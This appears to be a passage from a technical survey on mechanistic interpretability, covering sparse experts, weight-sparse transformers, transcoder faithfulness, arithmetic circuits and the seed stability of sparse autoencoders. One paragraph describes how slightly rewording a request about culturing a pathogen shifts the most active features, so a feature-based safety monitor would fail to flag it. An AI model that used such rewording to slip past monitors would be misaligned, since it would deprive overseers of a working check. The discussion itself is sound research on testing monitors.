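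Coherence alone is weak evidence, because nine choices among 32 experts allow about 35 trillion routes, so two tokens that share one are likely to be very similar. Ye and colleagues made a more informative comparison. A router with 32 experts computes 32 dot products, so it can use at most 32 directions in the residual stream. Each vector can therefore be split exactly into a part that the router uses and a part that cannot affect the routing. They clustered tokens by each part separately, again across nine layers. At least 95% of the groups were coherent in both cases, but groups based on the unused part mostly repeated a single token, with 1.1 different tokens per ten examples. Groups based on the part the router uses had 4.3, which suggests that routing tracks a token's function more than its spelling. The experiment does not show how changing the route would affect the output.

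These results show that many experts in routed networks have no simple description, even though they are separate by construction. So if a search of a dense layer finds only groups that are hard to interpret, the layer may still have sparse structure. The groups may be real but serve several purposes, or their roles may become clear only when they are viewed as part of a route.

### Very small experts

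Another way to make experts readable is to make them much smaller. MONET, an architecture from Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *MONET*, has 262,144 experts in every layer. In one version, each expert joins one of 512 first halves to one of 512 second halves:

Eᵢⱼ(x) = Vⱼ σ(Uᵢ x)

Here σ is the activation function, and the formula omits constant terms. The 512 · 512 experts are combinations of only 1,024 stored pieces, so they are far from independent. Each expert has a half in common with each of 1,022 others.

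At 4.1 billion parameters, the better of MONET's two versions averaged 51.1% on eight benchmarks, slightly below the 52.0% averaged by a dense model of similar size trained on the same amount of text.

In return, its experts are easier to remove selectively. Park and colleagues assigned an expert to one of 14 exam subjects if its routing probability there was at least twice as high as for any other subject. Deleting a subject's experts lowered accuracy in that subject by 0.4 to 5.5 points, usually more than in the other subjects. Accuracy could not fall much, however, because the model answered only about 35% of these four-choice questions correctly, and guessing would get 25%. The evidence is stronger for a version trained on code. Deleting the experts for one programming language lowered the share of problems solved within 100 attempts by 9 to 31 points in that language, but by less than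 2 points on average in the other five. OLMoE had no experts that met the same two-to-one threshold for any exam subject.

Schug's single-neuron linear experts are smaller still. Writing rᵢ and wᵢ for the directions that neuron i reads and writes, the layer computes

y = Σᵢ gᵢ(x) (rᵢ · x) wᵢ

A separate gating network keeps eight of the gates gᵢ and sets the rest to zero. The full layer adds up several such sums. Once the gates are fixed, the layer is a low-rank linear map, so all of its non-linearity comes from the choice of neurons. Adding an activation function to the neurons raised the perplexity of a 1.2-billion-parameter model from 18.2 to between 20.6 and 21.1.

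Unlike MONET, Schug's models matched or beat dense and mixture-of-experts models in perplexity at equal computation. But the training runs were small, and the models can take longer than dense ones for the same amount of computation because current chips handle dense operations much better.

The evidence on interpretability comes from a four-layer model trained on children's stories. Schug compared tokens by their gates and found that "dog" used similar neurons to words for other animals, and that names used similar neurons to pronouns. The nearest matches for "wore" had no apparent connection to it. To test whether the gates carry facts, Schug ran prompts such as "The turtle was" with gates taken from a prompt about another noun. The prediction moved only moderately towards the other noun's adjective, so the network must hold much of the fact elsewhere.

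### Transformers with few weights

The experts in most mixture-of-experts models are small dense networks. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) instead make the individual weights sparse. After every training step, they keep only the largest weights in each matrix and set the others to zero. The number they keep falls gradually over the first half of training, until as few as one weight in 1,000 remains. They also keep only the largest quarter of activations. Each neuron then has only a few input and output connections, which makes the network less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

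They trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two continuations. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that performs well when every other unit is fixed at its average value. These circuits had about a sixteenth as many connections as the circuits in a dense model with the same prediction loss. Deleting a circuit's units severely damaged performance on its task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

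One circuit uses nine connections to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the first dense layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, while another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string. The circuit's components have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, so a researcher might be able to understand them without knowing the task in advance.

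Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding tokens, so the average for two brackets falls from 0.2 over 10 tokens to 0.02 over 100. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would treat long nested lists as flat ones. It did, which is better evidence for the mechanism than a good fit on the inputs already studied.

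*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained individually, far more than in dense models.

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. For a fixed model size, removing more weights shrinks the circuits but worsens the predictions. Making the model wider while keeping the same number of non-zero weights shrinks the circuits and improves the predictions, but going beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights without losing interpretability has proved difficult. More complex tasks still involve units with several roles.

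### Bridges to dense models

Since weight-sparse models are unlikely ever to match the efficiency of dense ones, Gao and colleagues also tried using them to explain an existing dense model. They train a sparse model alongside "bridges", which translate activations between the two models before every attention and dense layer. An encoder maps the dense model's activations to the sparse model's, and a decoder maps them back. The training loss penalises translation errors. Hybrids that switch from one model to the other partway through are also trained to make the same predictions as the original dense model.

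In the main test, the researchers found a unit in the sparse model that tracks whether a quotation mark is single or double. On text with a double mark, they set the unit to its value for a single mark and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing with a single mark rose steeply. A similar edit, meant to make a line of code end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

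The test shows that the dense model represents the type of quotation mark along the direction the bridge found, but not that it computes the type with the same few connections as the sparse model. Like other replacements matched layer by layer, the sparse model can compute differently from the dense model inside each layer. It would also have few connections whatever it was imitating, because its training removes the others.

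Long lists caused errors in the sparse model's bracket circuit and in dense models of similar ability, which had no bridges to the sparse model. Both kinds of model may therefore judge nesting by some sort of average, but a dense model could spread that computation over thousands of weights.

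## Close approximations that compute in a different way

A sparse imitation can match a dense network's outputs but compute them in a different way. This is hard to check in an ordinary language model, because nobody knows how the model actually computes its outputs. Researchers have therefore tested imitations on networks whose computation they know, usually because they designed it.

### A feature that memorises one input

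Olah's toy model starts from a layer that computes the absolute value of every input entry, with the same pair of ReLU neurons per entry as the earlier |z| example. The training inputs are sparse, with most entries zero and the rest random numbers between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on these inputs recovers the layer's neurons almost exactly.

Olah then made one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), appear over and over, in one experiment as 5% of the data. The layer treats p like any other input, but the transcoder learned a special feature for it:

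p · ReLU(λ p · x − b)

With a suitable scale λ and threshold b, this "datapoint feature" fires on p and writes p. The features for the first three entries also changed direction, so they no longer fired on p.

A simplified version, limited to inputs without negative entries, shows why training favors this solution. The faithful transcoder has one feature per entry. The other transcoder has a datapoint feature with λ = 1 and b = 2. Its feature for the first entry is x₁ − x₂/2 − x₃/2, and its features for the second and third entries follow the same pattern.

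| First three entries | Correct output | Active features, faithful | Output with datapoint feature | Active features with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0, 0) | (0.6, 0, 0) | 1 | (0.6, 0, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | 3 | (1, 1, 1) | 1 |
| (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | 2 | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 2 |

On p, the datapoint feature replaces three features, which lowers the sparsity penalty. It gives a wrong answer on inputs like (1, 1, 0), but these are rare in sparse data and add little to the training error. Olah found that datapoint features need both a repeated input and pressure towards sparsity, and that whether they form depends on the product of the two.

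Real training text contains many repeated passages, and a language model may well memorise some of them itself. A datapoint feature in a real transcoder could therefore be correct, but inspecting the feature does not show whether it is.

Olah's remedy uses the Jacobian, the matrix of responses to small changes in the input. At p, raising the first input entry changes only the first output entry of the true layer, whereas the datapoint feature raises all three. Olah added a penalty on the difference between the two Jacobians:

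‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖²

Calculating the full Jacobians would take a great deal of compute, so training compares how the two layers respond to a change in a random direction. With this penalty, the datapoint feature disappeared, although the features for the first three entries stayed slightly off. Olah calls these results very preliminary and doubts that the Jacobians should match perfectly. If a layer in superposition spreads one feature over ten neurons, its Jacobian should have one strong response for that feature and nine weak ones for whatever else those neurons represent. A good description of the layer could ignore the weak responses. Training might also satisfy the penalty with features that have steep slopes but barely activate.

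### Two steps shortened to one

Cross-layer transcoders have more room for such shortcuts, because their features can write to every later layer. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 workshop paper, demonstrates one in a hand-built network that computes

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

Each input is 1 for true or −1 for false, and XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The network takes two steps:

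- First layer: e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)
- Second layer: i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

If a and c are true and b and d are false, then e, g and i are 1, and f and h are 0. If c and d are equal instead, then g, h and i are all 0.

The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. With enough pressure towards sparsity, it reproduced both layers perfectly without ever activating a second-layer feature. Eight first-layer features did everything. Four of them each detect one of the input combinations that make the whole expression true, and write the intermediate values and the final answer together. The other four detect a false XOR and cancel the matching intermediate values. For the final answer alone, the simplest table of this kind is

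i = ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3) + ReLU(a − b − c + d − 3) + ReLU(b − a + c − d − 3) + ReLU(b − a − c + d − 3)

This goes straight from the inputs to the answer. Separate transcoders for each layer found the true two-step computation.

The difference comes from the penalty. When the expression is true, three features are active in a faithful description, such as those for e, g and i. If each has an activation of 1 and a writing direction of length 1, their combined size is 3. A single feature that writes to all three has a joined writing direction of length √3, or about 1.7. The penalty depends on this joined length, so writing to more layers adds much less to the penalty than activating more features.

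In an online discussion, one reader suggested looking for inputs other than 1 and −1 on which the imitation gives wrong outputs, because unfaithfulness matters when it leads to wrong predictions. The researchers replied that two different procedures can agree even on unfamiliar inputs, as repeated addition and long multiplication do, so faithfulness requires more than matching outputs.

The four-term formula above supports their reply. It agrees with the network on every input between −1 and 1, including fractions. They disagree only outside that range, for example at a = 1.25, b = −1.25 and c = d = 0, where the network gives 0.5 and the formula gives 0. Changing an intermediate value is a much quicker test. When a and c are true and b and d are false, setting e to 0 after the first layer changes the network's answer from 1 to 0. The formula doesn't use e, so its answer stays at 1.

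Another reader asked whether the missing step matters, since one layer could compute the whole function. The researchers answered that a cross-layer transcoder is meant to show how the network solved the task, and this network used two steps.

### Signs of the same shortcut in language models

In GPT-2, the researchers' cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while separate transcoders they trained the same way had similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the influence on the top prediction in cross-layer graphs came from features in the first two layers. With separate transcoders, the influence built up steadily with depth.

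The two tools also produced conflicting explanations of how Gemma completes the MIT licence, a software licence that many files copy word for word. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model predicts "sell". With separate transcoders, the graph combines features that promote forms of "sell" with features that respond to lists of present-tense verbs. Pushing the verb-list features below zero changed the prediction to "selling", and a similar edit worked on a licence the researchers had made up. The cross-layer graph has no counterpart to these features and connects "sell" almost directly to the words of the prompt, which suggests pure memorisation.

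The steering result is good evidence that Gemma has a general mechanism for verb lists and uses it here. But nobody knows the true circuit, and the researchers accept that the model may rely on memory, in which case the separate transcoders add steps that don't exist in the model. The two sets of Gemma transcoders also came from different projects, so some of the disagreement may reflect how each set was trained.

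The researchers' preferred remedy is to penalise the writing direction for each layer separately, which would increase the penalty on long-range features, but they had not tested it. A reader who tried something similar on Qwen 3 saw little change in how active features were spread across layers.

### A language model with a known answer

The Boolean network has only 16 inputs. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) provides a more realistic test with a five-layer language model trained on children's stories. Each feed-forward layer has 8,192 ReLU neurons but keeps only the eight largest activations, so its output is a sum of at most eight known vectors. The neurons are also fairly easy to interpret. Given short descriptions of them, a judge model could tell when they fired with 87% accuracy, compared with 61% for neurons in a dense model that predicts text equally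 well.

They trained an autoencoder and a transcoder on the middle layer, each with 8,192 features. For each true neuron, they found the learned feature with the highest cosine similarity, then averaged these similarities. A perfect match scores 1, and random directions would score about 0.24.

| Active features | Relative error: autoencoder | Relative error: transcoder | Writing directions: autoencoder | Writing directions: transcoder | Reading directions: transcoder |
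|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.8% | 2.4% | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.49 |
| 8 | 3.6% | 0.9% | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| 16 | 2.5% | 0.7% | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.59 |

The transcoder did better throughout, including with two other sparsity rules. This is surprising because the autoencoder has the easier task, and its main assumption, that every output is a sparse sum of fixed vectors, holds exactly here. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that predicting a layer's output from its input is a stronger constraint than rebuilding the output, and their results support this.

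Still, it is hard to imagine a more favourable case for a transcoder. With eight active features, it has the same form, width and sparsity as the layer, so it could copy the layer exactly. It leaves less than 1% of the output unexplained, but its writing directions have an average similarity of only 0.71 to the true ones, so they share about half their squared length. The reading directions share about a third.

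These averages may exaggerate the problem. They give a neuron that almost never fires the same weight as one that fires often, and a reading direction can differ harmlessly from the true one wherever the inputs don't vary. Even so, an approximation can clearly reach a 99% fit with parts that only roughly resemble the real ones.

Korznikov and colleagues also ran the process in reverse, training an ordinary dense layer of 1,024 neurons to copy the sparse layer. The copy had a relative error of 7.8%. Each of its neurons mixed many sparse ones, with about 150 accounting for 80% of the mixture. One dense neuron combined body parts, time expressions and two other unrelated patterns. This dense layer therefore imitates a much wider sparse one, as the superposition hypothesis proposes. A harder test, which they do not report, would be to train a transcoder on the dense copy and see whether it recovers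 the sparse layer's 8,192 neurons.

### Comparing years in GPT-2

Researchers rarely know in advance how an ordinary language model computes its output, but they had already worked out part of how GPT-2 completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Certain neurons promote years after the starting year, whatever that year is, and suppress earlier ones. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* trained a cross-layer transcoder on GPT-2 and checked whether it would reveal the same mechanism.

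The match was partial. Several influential features do promote larger numbers, but some hardly depend on the starting year. The most influential feature for one answer mainly promotes numbers above 60, so it would favour 62 even when the starting year is 1790. Other features are extremely narrow. One affects the prediction only when the starting year is 11, and another only when it is between 6 and 14. Together, the features look more like a table of special cases than the general comparison found in the neurons.

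This result is weaker evidence of unfaithfulness than the Boolean example. Goodfire selected the features using a single prompt with the year 1711, which favours features specific to 11. It suggests that averaging over many prompts might give a cleaner circuit. The analysis also measures each feature's effect in isolation, although features can correct one another.

### Lookup tables and circles in arithmetic

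Ameisen and colleagues also found lookup features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their graph for 36 + 59 has two parallel routes. One estimates that the sum is near 92. In the other, a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" activates a feature for sums that end in 5. Combining the two gives 95.

The "6 + 9" lookup feature affects the model's output. It is also active in a journal citation, where the model can work out the year by adding the volume number, 36, to 1959, the year before the journal was founded. When the same team replaced this feature with one for "9 + 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

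In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found that three other language models represent numbers along a helix and add them by a procedure like turning the dial of a clock. Removing the helix from a layer's activations harmed addition about as much as removing the activations entirely.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay et al., 2026) traces addition in Llama 3.1 8B down to individual neurons. The model represents a number by its positions on several circles, which give its remainders after division by 2, 5, 10 and so on. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* illustrates this with 6 + 8. On the circle for 5, the remainders 1 and 3 add up to 4. On the circle for 10, the remainders 6 and 8 add up to 14, which leaves a remainder of 4. The circles together identify the sum as 14. Most of this happens in the 28 neurons mentioned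 earlier, which are all in one layer. Removing them cut accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while removing all the other neurons in that layer cut it only to 86%.

Llama evidently works out "six months after August" by adding ordinary numbers first and converting the total to a month in later layers. In the same study, Feucht and colleagues copied the part of the activations that holds the result into an ordinary addition prompt. The model tended to answer 14, the sum of 6 and 8 (August being the eighth month), or sometimes 114, and it never answered with a month. Questions whose answer is September led to 9 or 21, depending on the sum. Llama also represents the months on a circle, and rotating halfway around it from August would give the right answer, February, so rotation is a plausible but wrong account of how the model gets there.

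The lookup features and the circles come from different models, so they do not directly contradict each other and could describe similar computations. A sparse dictionary has no unit for a position on a circle, but it can cover the last digits of all sums with 100 features, one for each pair of digits, and activate one at a time. A circle covers all 100 pairs in two dimensions, but in Llama this takes several neurons at once. The sparsity penalty would therefore favour the lookup table of 100 features even if the model used a circle.

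Some of Llama's own neurons also resemble table entries. In questions about the time of day, one neuron uses one of its two readings to detect starting hours that are multiples of five, and the other to detect added numbers that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 5. The circle appears only when the outputs of several such neurons are added together. Olah distinguishes unfaithful descriptions from true but needlessly complicated ones, and suggests that replacing a continuous shape with many discrete features may be an example of the second kind. The Haiku features may be such a case, but showing this would require looking for circles in Haiku itself.

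### Checks that miss a different route

Reconstruction error is the most common check, and every imitation in the designed examples would have passed it. Researchers still often treat it as a measure of faithfulness. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), for instance, reports explained variance and relative error as "faithfulness". Mazur and colleagues replaced all 32 dense layers of an image generator with transcoders and found that the pictures kept their overall composition. They concluded that the transcoders were faithful enough for circuit analysis, but similar pictures show only that the outputs are similar.

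Attribution graph scores measure how much influence passes through features instead of error nodes. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) tests two of these scores by editing one fact in a language model while keeping the old cross-layer transcoder. On prompts about the edited fact, the replacement score, which counts only routes that avoid error nodes entirely, fell by about 0.3. The completeness score fell by only about 0.06 because it also gives credit for partly explained routes. Neither score changed much on unrelated prompts. The replacement score can therefore reveal that a transcoder no longer fits the model. It would not detect the Boolean shortcut, which leaves no errors for the error nodes to absorb.

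A decomposition can have features that are easy to describe and still compute differently from the original network, as the Boolean shortcut does. In GPT-2, Goodfire found that the texts that activate a feature sometimes suggest a role that differs from its measured effect. One feature favours numbers above 60, but it fires just before the larger years in a passage, so its examples look like a comparison of dates. Another acts only on the starting year 11 but fires in a wide range of texts.

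### Checks that can reveal one

An approximation can match the original on ordinary inputs but compute its outputs differently, and unusual inputs can expose the difference, as (1, 1, 0) does in Olah's example. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, reworded sentences and compared the 20 most active dictionary features before and after. In transcoders for Gemma 2 2B, replacing one word with a synonym reduced the average overlap to 0.57 on the Jaccard index, or about 14 or 15 shared features. Having a language model rephrase the whole sentence reduced it to 0.31, or between nine and ten shared features.

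A change in features may come from the model processing the new sentence differently rather than from a fault in the dictionary. GPT-2 changed its next-word prediction for 21% of the single-synonym edits. A fairer test compares the original and the imitation on the same reworded input. Ladner and Althoff do this with formal verification, which proves an upper limit on how far the two can differ across a whole region of inputs. They found substantial gaps in every layer of GPT-2, and larger ones in later layers. Retraining one autoencoder with this test in mind lowered the proven limit by about 90%.

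An approximation can provably match a network's outputs across a whole region and still compute them differently. The four-term formula, for example, agrees with the Boolean network everywhere between −1 and 1 but leaves out a step. Detecting such differences requires intervening on the intermediate values, for instance by setting e to 0 or moving Llama's sum into another prompt. Comparing Jacobians and searching for harmful combinations of ablations are more systematic versions of the same idea.

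Interventions can also miss mechanisms, because researchers tend to test only the steps in their description. Checking every feature in Gemma's cross-layer graph for the MIT licence would not reveal a verb-list mechanism that the graph omits. The workshop paper therefore suggests starting from the original network. If removing a layer's neurons changes the answer but the transcoder has few or no active features in that layer, the description probably omits part of the computation.

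### When an unfaithful description is still useful

The Boolean lookup table is right in all 16 cases, so it is enough for someone who only needs to predict outputs on familiar inputs. The reader who proposed testing other inputs cared about unfaithfulness only if it caused wrong predictions on those inputs. That standard is sensible for predicting behaviour, but people rarely know in advance which unfamiliar inputs will matter.

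Monitoring can require even less, because a monitor for dangerous requests only needs features that are active when the request is dangerous, regardless of how the model computes its answer. Olah similarly argues that an autoencoder's features are a valid guide to what the activations contain, as long as the features are clean and explain the activations. One can test such a monitor on labelled examples, but these should include reworded requests. In one of Ladner and Althoff's examples, the most active features for a request about culturing a pathogen describe pathogens, but after a small change of wording, the most active features describe workplace culture. A monitor that relied on the most active features would fail to flag the reworded request.

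An unfaithful description can also suggest what to test next. Goodfire's transcoder has a feature that nobody had been looking for, which favours even years after odd ones and also fires in phrases such as "pros and cons". Researchers can now check whether GPT-2 itself uses such a feature.

For other purposes, we need to know how the model computes its output. For example, to predict how Gemma will handle a licence it wasn't trained on, we need to know whether it relies on grammar or on memory, and the two kinds of transcoder lead to opposite conclusions.

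## Whether a decomposition is unique and beats controls

The two kinds of transcoder that gave different results for Gemma and the MIT licence had different designs, but even two runs of the same method on the same data can produce different units. If several decompositions fit a layer equally well, a good fit does not show that any one of them identifies the layer's real parts. A good fit is also weak evidence if the method would do just as well on a network that had learned nothing.

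### Changing only the random seed

A sparse dictionary starts training from random weights set by a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested how much the final features depend on the seed. They trained two autoencoders with 32,768 features each on the output of a dense layer in Pythia-160M. Both saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only the starting weights differed.

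The order of features in a dictionary is arbitrary, so the features first had to be paired up. This was done with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity, once for reading directions and once for writing directions. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

Only 42% of the features were shared, and 30% for a dense layer in Llama 3 8B with 131,000 features per dictionary. The overlap shrank as dictionaries grew and as more features were active, and increased with longer training.

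With seven more seeds, about 35% of a dictionary's features still had no match in any of the other eight. If every feature had the same 58% chance of going unmatched in each comparison, only about 1% would be unmatched in all eight (0.58⁸). Features must therefore differ greatly in how often they recur, with some appearing in nearly every run and others in almost none. The unmatched features were harder to describe on average, but many were clear. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its similarity to the feature it was paired with in the other dictionary was only 0.10.

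Two such dictionaries can be compatible. If the layer has more features than a dictionary can hold, each run may find a different subset of them. Or the runs may describe the same activity using different directions. For example, three features 120 degrees apart can rebuild any vector in a plane, and so can the same three rotated by 60 degrees. Each feature then has a similarity of only 0.5 to its closest counterpart, so the comparison would count no features as shared.

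### More stable dictionaries

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev et al., 2026) trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on the residual stream of GPT-2. For each feature, it calculated the share of the other 95 runs that contained a similar writing direction. About 52% of the features recurred in at least 95% of those runs, and about 10% in at most 5%.

Removing unstable features did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions than removing stable ones, even though Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features to allow for their weaker and rarer activity. Unstable features were also more likely to respond to surface details. Automatic descriptions mentioned substrings for 39% of them, compared with 11% of stable features.

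Gerasimov and colleagues suspect that many unstable features are different choices of direction within a subspace that all runs share. They tested this on artificial data with 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Those 20 recurred only about a quarter of the time, while the other 80 recurred in nearly every run. In GPT-2, the unstable features of one run spanned much the same subspace as those of another. However, that subspace has an effective size of about 60% of the available dimensions, so a lot of overlap is unsurprising.

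The sparsity rule makes a large difference to stability, as these results for GPT-2 show.

| Sparsity rule | Active features | Variance explained | Features in at least 95% of runs | Features in at most 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| Hierarchical TopK (trained at several active counts) | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU (learned thresholds) | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
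| TopK (keeps the k largest) | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

More training helped TopK only up to a point. The share of unstable features levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

A more direct remedy is to combine runs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several dictionaries, dropped near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that recurred most often and tuned them briefly. The combined dictionary explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one. But it is stable because they selected features that recur, and a feature may recur because the training method favours it rather than because the network uses it. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that a dictionary's functional behaviour does not guarantee reproducible features.

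Seed dependence affects VPD as well as autoencoders, since VPD's components matched only partly between runs. Single neurons avoid this problem because they are already part of the network and require no separate training.

### Many explanations of one small network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) looks for competing explanations in a network small enough to search exhaustively. The network computes XOR and has two inputs and two hidden layers of three neurons each.

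They first enumerated every circuit (every subset of neurons and connections that links the inputs to the output) and ran each one with the rest of the network removed. Of these, 85 computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read the neurons in each of those 85 circuits as logic gates and found 45,543 consistent readings, an average of 536 per circuit.

The same neuron can be read as two different logic gates. Suppose a neuron outputs a + b, where a and b are each 0 or 1. It computes "a or b" if we count outputs above 0.5 as true, and "a and b" if we count only outputs above 1.5 as true. Part of this ambiguity comes from describing the neuron as a logic gate, because "a + b" describes it without a cut-off.

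Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and searching for neurons that carry its intermediate values. XOR has many algorithms, such as "a or b, but not both" and "a without b, or b without a". To test a match causally, they gave one step of the algorithm the value it would have on a different input, made the matching change in the neurons, and checked that the two outputs still agreed. They tried two algorithms. Both passed perfectly, and together they fitted the network in 159 different ways.

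Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of ways to fit an algorithm rose from 8 to 3,700. Training a network on several logic gates together reduced the number of explanations, but the effect was no longer significant beyond four gates. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

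The circuit test used here is weaker than VPD's because it only checks what happens when everything outside the circuit is removed at once. A stricter test would probably leave fewer than 85 circuits. Language models learn far more tasks than these networks, which might reduce the number of circuits that pass, but they are also far larger, which might increase it.

### What it means to accept several descriptions

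One reply is that science often keeps several descriptions of the same thing. Classical mechanics has Lagrangian and Hamiltonian forms, which use different underlying quantities but predict the same motions. Descriptions can also differ in level. We could correctly describe a dense layer in terms of either neurons or broader features, just as we can describe a program by its machine instructions or its algorithm.

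This is a good answer when the explanations are at different levels, but it does not cover the XOR results. Méloux and colleagues fixed both the behaviour to explain and the kind of explanation, so their candidates conflict at the same level. Preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate.

A more modest reply is that uniqueness does not matter, because an explanation only has to predict and control the network's behaviour. Paulo and Belrose take a similar view when they call a dictionary a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a list of the features the model truly uses. But this reply concedes a lot, because if the list of features changes with the random seed, the number of features is not a fact about the layer, and failing to find a feature is little evidence that the model lacks the concept. Some researchers had hoped to list all of a model's features,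 because they would need a complete list to verify, for example, that the model would never lie.

### Dictionaries for networks that learned nothing

Heap and colleagues tested whether standard scores can tell a trained network from a random one. They trained autoencoders on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of these models with random weights. In one version, they redrew every weight matrix at random but kept its mean and variance. A language model then described what activates each feature and used the description to judge whether the words highlighted in other passages also activate it.

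In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped. The scores fell to near chance when Heap and colleagues gave the trained model a new random vector each time a word occurred, so they were not high for everything. In the smallest models, the random networks scored noticeably lower than the trained ones.

A random network can score well because it still processes the same word similarly each time. A dictionary can therefore find a feature for "cat" that is accurately described as "the word cat". Consistent with this, features in random networks mostly responded to one or a few tokens at every depth, while features in trained networks responded to a wider range in later layers. The dictionary may well describe the random network correctly, but it describes structure that did not come from training.

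Other measures do separate trained networks from random ones, and Heap and colleagues do not rule out that dictionaries find more in trained networks. They cite earlier work on chess, in which autoencoders found considerably more meaningful structure in trained transformers than in random ones. Gerasimov and colleagues give the most direct reply. When they repeated their seed test on a GPT-2 with random weights, most features were now unstable and few recurred reliably, although automatic descriptions could still score well. At least in this one model, seed stability therefore revealed a difference between trained and random weights that the description scores did not.

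### Dictionaries that are partly random

In their sanity checks, Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained network but randomised part of the dictionary. They worked mainly with Gemma 2 2B and dictionaries of 73,728 features. One version fixed the writing directions at random values and trained everything else, and another did the same with the reading directions. A third, "soft-frozen" version let the writing directions change but kept their cosine similarity to their random starting values at 0.8 or above.

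With 160 active features, a fully trained dictionary explained 85% of the variance, the soft-frozen one 79%, and the two fully frozen ones 58% and 60%. On a test of whether changing features can edit one fact about a city without disturbing others, the trained and soft-frozen dictionaries both scored about 0.73 and the fully frozen ones about 0.6. The gaps were smallest on a test that picks the single best feature for detecting a concept, where some of the many features will fit almost any concept by chance. In one comparison, random writing directions matched the trained dictionary at 0.70.

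The soft-frozen results are less damaging than they look, because the soft-frozen directions are not very random. A vector that keeps a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still reach a similarity of 0.6 to a direction perpendicular to that starting point. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so the soft-frozen features could still learn a lot. The fully frozen versions are the cleaner control, and trained dictionaries clearly beat them on reconstruction and editing.

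Korznikov and colleagues introduced the soft-frozen version because they noticed that ordinary training leaves many directions close to where they started. This could help explain why the seed matters so much, and it means that dictionaries can agree just because they started from the same seed. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that all the autoencoders in the original Gemma Scope collection shared a seed, and they suspect that an earlier success in matching features across its layers depended on this.

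An autoencoder can fit its data well and still miss most of the true features. Korznikov and colleagues tested this on artificial data by mixing 3,200 known features into 100 dimensions, with some features much more common than others. Four kinds of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the true features, while the other three, including BatchTopK, recovered only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common ones. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% and BatchTopK almost none. Yet Gerasimov and colleagues found the two about equally stable across random seeds in GPT-2, so this stability may not show which method's features are closer to the true ones.

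These experiments all used autoencoders. Korznikov and colleagues did not test transcoders or crosscoders, and they do not assume that either would show the same gaps.

### Matching the control to the claim

Each control removes one thing and keeps the rest, so it can test only claims about what it removes.

| Control | What it keeps | What it removes | Claim it can test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | The architecture and the text | Everything the network learned | Training produced the structure |
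| Shuffled groups | The units and how often each is active | Which units belong together | The units form real groups |
| Inputs with matched covariance | The trained layer, and the inputs' variances and correlations | Any sparse structure in the inputs | The fit depends on that structure |
| Random directions | The trained network and the dictionary's size | Learned reading or writing directions | The learned directions matter |

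The wrong control can make a result look stronger than it is. Beating a network with random weights does not show that a method has grouped neurons correctly, because almost any grouping might do better on a trained network than on a random one. Claims about groups need to be tested against shuffled groups, like the arbitrary splits of T5's neurons. Similarly, Boix-Adsera's test with Gaussian inputs does not show whether training produced the experts' advantage.

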